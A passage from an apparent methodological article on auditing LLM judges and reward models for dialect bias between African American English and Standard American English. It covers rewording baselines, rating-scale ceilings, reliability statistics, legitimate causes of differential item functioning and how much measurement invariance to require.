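Errors in producing the texts can also create a false difference. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a set of Turkish and English texts for testing whether judges notice false answers. A length limit meant for the judges' verdicts also applied to the model that wrote the false answers, and cut some of them down to a few words. This created a 32-point difference between the languages, large enough to pass the usual statistical tests. Statistical significance doesn't rule out this kind of error, because every repetition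 uses the same broken texts. Comparing the lengths of the texts in each language, or reading 20 of them, would probably have revealed the mistake.

An audit can also go wrong when its pairs are fine but unevenly distributed. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) examined whether rewording a judge's instructions changed the gap between racial groups in ratings of job applications. An apparent effect vanished when the researchers compared only applications common to the different wordings, leaving estimates of −0.01 and −0.02 rating points with confidence intervals that included zero. Giving every application the same quota of each group confirmed this. A dialect audit should likewise use every prompt equally often in each dialect, particularly when it drops failed conversions, which may be more common for some topics than others.

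### Harmless rewrites as a baseline

Rewriting a text within one dialect shows how much scores move from rewording alone. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) built a similar baseline for translated tests of social bias. The study tested ten language models on 362 pairs of continuations, one stereotyped and one not, in English and seven other languages. The score is 0.5 if a model assigns both continuations the same probability, and the average in English was 0.536. For the baseline, Kumar reworded the English items, mostly by translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back.

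Rewording alone produced an average gap of 0.008. The score fell by 0.030 in Hindi and by 0.007 in Spanish, but the Spanish drop is no more than rewording produces. For all ten models, the average in every other language was lower than in English, so without the rewording baseline a researcher could have concluded that all ten were less biased in Spanish too.

An average gap measured without its sign is above zero even when nothing has changed. If the changes to individual items have a standard deviation of s, the expected size of the gap for n items is

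s × √(2 / (πn)).

With s = 0.20 and n = 360, this is 0.008, so most of Kumar's baseline comes from the choice of items. Kumar therefore decided whether a shift was real by using a test that keeps the sign of each change.

In a dialect experiment, the person or program that converts an SAE answer into AAE could also write a second SAE version, changing about as many words. If conversion to AAE lowers the score by 0.5 points and the SAE rewrite lowers it by 0.2, only the remaining 0.3 points need an explanation specific to AAE. AAE speakers could reword AAE answers in the same way. The amount of change has to match, because a lighter rewrite makes the baseline too low. Kumar's translations into German and back often returned the original sentence and gave the smallest gap.

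A rewording baseline doesn't account for errors that only dialect conversion introduces, such as misusing habitual "be", so speakers of African American English still have to check the translations. Kumar judged every translation and repeated the analysis with only the faithful ones. The average drop beyond the effect of rewording was 0.018 for the faithful translations and 0.020 for all of them, so translation errors explained little of the drop.

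Kumar also tested whether the audit could miss a real bias by adding shifts of known size to the reworded English items. The audit detected a shift of 0.06 in 94 per cent of trials, 0.04 in 70 per cent and 0.02 in only 19 per cent. Researchers who find no dialect bias should do the same, for example by subtracting 0.2 points from the scores of one set of SAE rewrites and checking how often the test detects the shift.

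### Interactions created by ceilings and rounding

A limited rating scale can create an interaction between dialect and quality, and so the appearance of non-uniform DIF. Suppose a judge would take two points off every AAE answer's score on an unlimited scale, but can't give more than 5:

| Quality | SAE score without a limit | AAE score without a limit | SAE rating | AAE rating | Gap in ratings |
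|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Middle | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| High | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Without the limit, scores rise by two points per quality level in both dialects, and the DIF is uniform. A linear regression on the ratings gives a slope of 1 for SAE and 2 for AAE. The judge appears to separate good answers from bad ones better in AAE, and to treat the best answers equally.

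A ceiling can also hide non-uniform DIF. If the AAE scores without a limit were 3, 4 and 5, their slope would be 1, half the true SAE slope. But the ceiling limits the SAE ratings to 3, 5 and 5, which also have a slope of 1, so the regression shows no difference.

Reward model scores usually have no upper limit, but probabilities can't exceed 1. When scores are converted to Bradley-Terry probabilities, losing one point of margin between two responses lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.50 if the margin was 1, but only from 0.95 to 0.88 if it was 3. A reward model that loses one point of margin on every pair will therefore seem least affected on the easiest pairs.

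Judges that rarely give the lowest scores cause the opposite problem. *CoMPASS* (2026) uses AI judges to measure how far chatbots encourage users to treat them as companions. It subtracts the score for ordinary control conversations from the score for conversations that invite this behaviour. One judge gave the controls an average of 0.29, while the other rarely gave a zero and averaged 1.21. The difference was negative in one of 24 comparisons with the first judge and eight of 24 with the second, although both ranked the chatbots almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98).

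Audits of combined groups are especially prone to finding interactions that don't exist. Suppose a reward model takes 0.3 points off AAE answers and 0.4 off medical ones. AAE medical answers then lose 0.7 points, more than either group alone, even though the model adds no extra penalty for the combination. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) tested the common practice of flagging a combination when it is further from the baseline than each of its parts. In 150 artificial datasets with no interactions, a standard version of this test falsely flagged an average of 66 of the 738 combinations.

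The paper's method compares each combination with the sum of its separate effects, and it raised almost no false flags (0.09 per dataset) when the answers were continuous. Rounding the answers to a questionnaire scale created interactions, because the same small shift can push one answer over a rounding boundary and leave another unchanged. After rounding, the method raised at least one false flag in 20 per cent of datasets, and other published methods did so in at least 73 per cent.

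### Remedies for a limited scale

One remedy is the many-facet Rasch model, which is designed for ordered ratings and doesn't assume that the step from 4 to 5 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends this model and warns that treating ratings as evenly spaced can reverse an estimated effect, and that collecting more data doesn't fix this.

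The choice of statistical model can matter even when few ratings are at the ends of the scale. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* (2026), people rated captions from 1 to 7, and fewer than 21 per cent of the quality ratings in any condition were at either end. Linear and ordinal models agreed on which effects were significant, except for the interaction between caption source, caption delay and the rater's hearing status. A group audit is meant to detect this kind of effect.

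A Tobit model treats the highest rating as "5 or more" and the lowest as "1 or less". *The As-If Machine* (2026), a survey experiment with people, used one to check whether ceilings had hidden changes in attitude, and found no evidence that they had. A simpler check is to leave out the texts near the ceiling. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) did this when studying how prior scores affect AI judges. Away from the top of the five-point scale, 50 of the 60 shifts were still downward, with an average of −0.23, so the ceiling alone didn't explain the effect.

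Researchers can also repeat the analysis on several scales. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) compared two accuracy gains using percentage points, log-odds and the share of errors removed. The same gain was larger on all three scales, but the share of a benchmark improvement that failed to carry over to real data ranged from 60 to 80 per cent depending on the scale. The most robust kind of interaction is a dialect gap that changes direction. If poor AAE answers consistently score above equally poor SAE ones, and good AAE answers score below equally good SAE ones, stretching or squeezing the scale can't remove the pattern.

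None of these methods can recover information missing from the ratings. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated a test so easy that a quarter of the examinees answered everything correctly, and notes that no model can separate examinees with identical data. If most answers in both dialects get 5 out of 5, the audit needs harder prompts or a more demanding rubric.

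### Reliability figures that describe the test set

Classical test theory, the older statistical theory of exams, includes several measures of reliability that can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that these measures can reflect the texts more than the judge. Zhu wrote short science answers that each contained a known selection of ten points from a checklist, so the correct verdict on every point was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked which points were present, giving usable verdicts for 180 answers.

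One common statistic, KR-20, measures how consistently a set of yes-or-no items ranks the responses. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts, which looks poor, but 0.523 for the correct verdicts. A perfect judge would therefore have looked no better. For K items with an average correlation of r, a standard version of the statistic is

K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r).

The checklist points had an average correlation of only 0.098, because Zhu had chosen them at random for each answer. With ten points, the KR-20 formula gives 0.52. In simulations, varying how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68, although the judge's error rate stayed at 4.72 per cent.

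A difference in how much answer quality varies between dialects could create false evidence of unequal treatment. Suppose a judge's errors have a variance of 0.3 in both dialects, but answer quality has a variance of 0.7 in SAE and 0.3 in AAE. Reliability is then 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.70 in SAE but 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.50 in AAE. The judge would seem less reliable in AAE only because the AAE answers are more alike in quality. Zhu makes the same objection to the minimum reliability of 0.7 in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*.

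Another statistic, the dependability index, is easy to mistake for the chance that a pass or fail decision is correct. At four pass marks, the index ranged from 0.52 to 0.74, while the judge's decisions were correct 90 to 96 per cent of the time.

Zhu recommends also computing each statistic from the correct verdicts, to show what a perfect judge would get on the same texts. The judge's error rates are more informative than a single reliability figure. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 10.4 per cent of the missing points as present and rejected only 0.1 per cent of those that were there. Reporting both rates for each dialect would show whether the judge overlooks more correct points in African American English.

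### DIF with a legitimate cause

A correct finding of DIF doesn't establish that a test is unfair. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, trained language models to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 school test items, then looked for the words behind the predictions. Many of those words reflected subtopics the tests were meant to cover. For instance, if one group of students has learned less geometry, geometry items will show DIF when students are matched on their overall mathematics score. Removing those items would remove the DIF, but the test would no longer cover geometry.

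A test of a reward model can make a real difference in quality look like bias. If a researcher matches medical answers only on factual accuracy, one group's answers may score lower because they contain fewer warnings about side effects, and the developer may have wanted the reward model to value those warnings. The researcher should find out which feature of the answers lowers the score, then consider whether that feature is part of quality.

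DIF sometimes has no clear explanation. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looked for question content that could explain DIF between families of language models on benchmarks. Two AI annotators labelled the questions on ten yes-or-no properties without knowing which questions showed DIF, and no property met the study's criteria under both annotators' labels. The largest difference, for spatial and temporal questions, was 9.6 percentage points with one annotator's labels and 0.8 with the other's. The study also notes that its adjustment for ability may be incomplete, in which case poor matching may have produced some of the DIF.

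### Whether an answer should match the user's dialect

When a user writes in AAE, a reward model that scores an SAE answer above the same answer in AAE may be biased, or its scores may match the user's preference. In *Finding a Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) asked AAE speakers to rate chatbots that used different amounts of AAE. The speakers preferred chatbots that answered in SAE, and their ratings of qualities such as trustworthiness tended to fall as the amount of AAE rose.

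A speaker of African American English may expect Standard American English from a medical or educational service, or find it insulting when a company's software uses the dialect without being asked. These are good reasons not to make every chatbot imitate its user. If quality means what the user prefers, part of the score gap in such cases is impact, meaning a real difference in quality rather than bias.

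But language models wrote the chatbots' AAE, so the speakers may have disliked the imitation more than the dialect. Their ratings may also reflect being taught at school and at work that SAE sounds more competent. An average preference doesn't justify ignoring a user who asks for an answer in AAE. The finding also doesn't apply to judges that grade people's own writing, such as a student's explanation of a correct solution in AAE, because that writing isn't a chatbot's imitation.

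A reasonable policy is to treat an answer's dialect as part of its quality only when the user has expressed a preference or the task requires a particular variety. An audit could separately test prompts in which the user requests AAE, SAE or neither. A reward model that still scores an SAE answer higher when the user has requested AAE is wrong under almost any definition of quality. For prompts with no dialect request, the researcher could report the score gap alongside the preferences of AAE speakers who have read both answers.

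### How much invariance to require

Researchers disagree about whether Meredith's strict level of invariance, which includes equal error variances, is too much to ask.

The argument for comparing more than average scores is that decisions affect individual responses. Filters and best-of-N sampling select the highest-scoring responses, so they favour a group whose scores are noisier.

The argument against requiring equal error variances is that random errors that average zero don't change a group's expected score, so comparing averages only requires equal intercepts and slopes. Exact equality is also implausible, and a test with a large enough sample will always reject it. Suppose equally good responses average 6 in both dialects, with a standard deviation of 0.50 in SAE and 0.52 in AAE. With 10,000 responses in each, the difference between the standard deviations is about four times its standard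 error. Yet if the scores are normally distributed, a cutoff of 6.5 accepts 15.9 per cent of the SAE responses and 16.8 per cent of the AAE ones, and few developers would change a reward model because of that gap.

Some comparisons hold up despite much larger failures. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) measured the cultural values of 20 language models while varying the topic, the role given to the model and, for some models, the language and sampling temperature. A model's score could shift by more than 20 per cent of the scale, but the models stayed in largely the same order. A shift that large could be acceptable for ranking models, but not for applying one cutoff to every language, because the cutoff could then admit most of the texts in one language and few in another.

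Both sides are right about different uses. Equal error variance matters for a filter or for best-of-N sampling across dialects, but comparing average scores doesn't require it. For either use, a pass or fail on strict invariance is less useful than an estimate of the harm, such as the difference in acceptance rates between equally good responses at the developer's planned cutoff. The developer can set the largest tolerable difference in advance, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below it.
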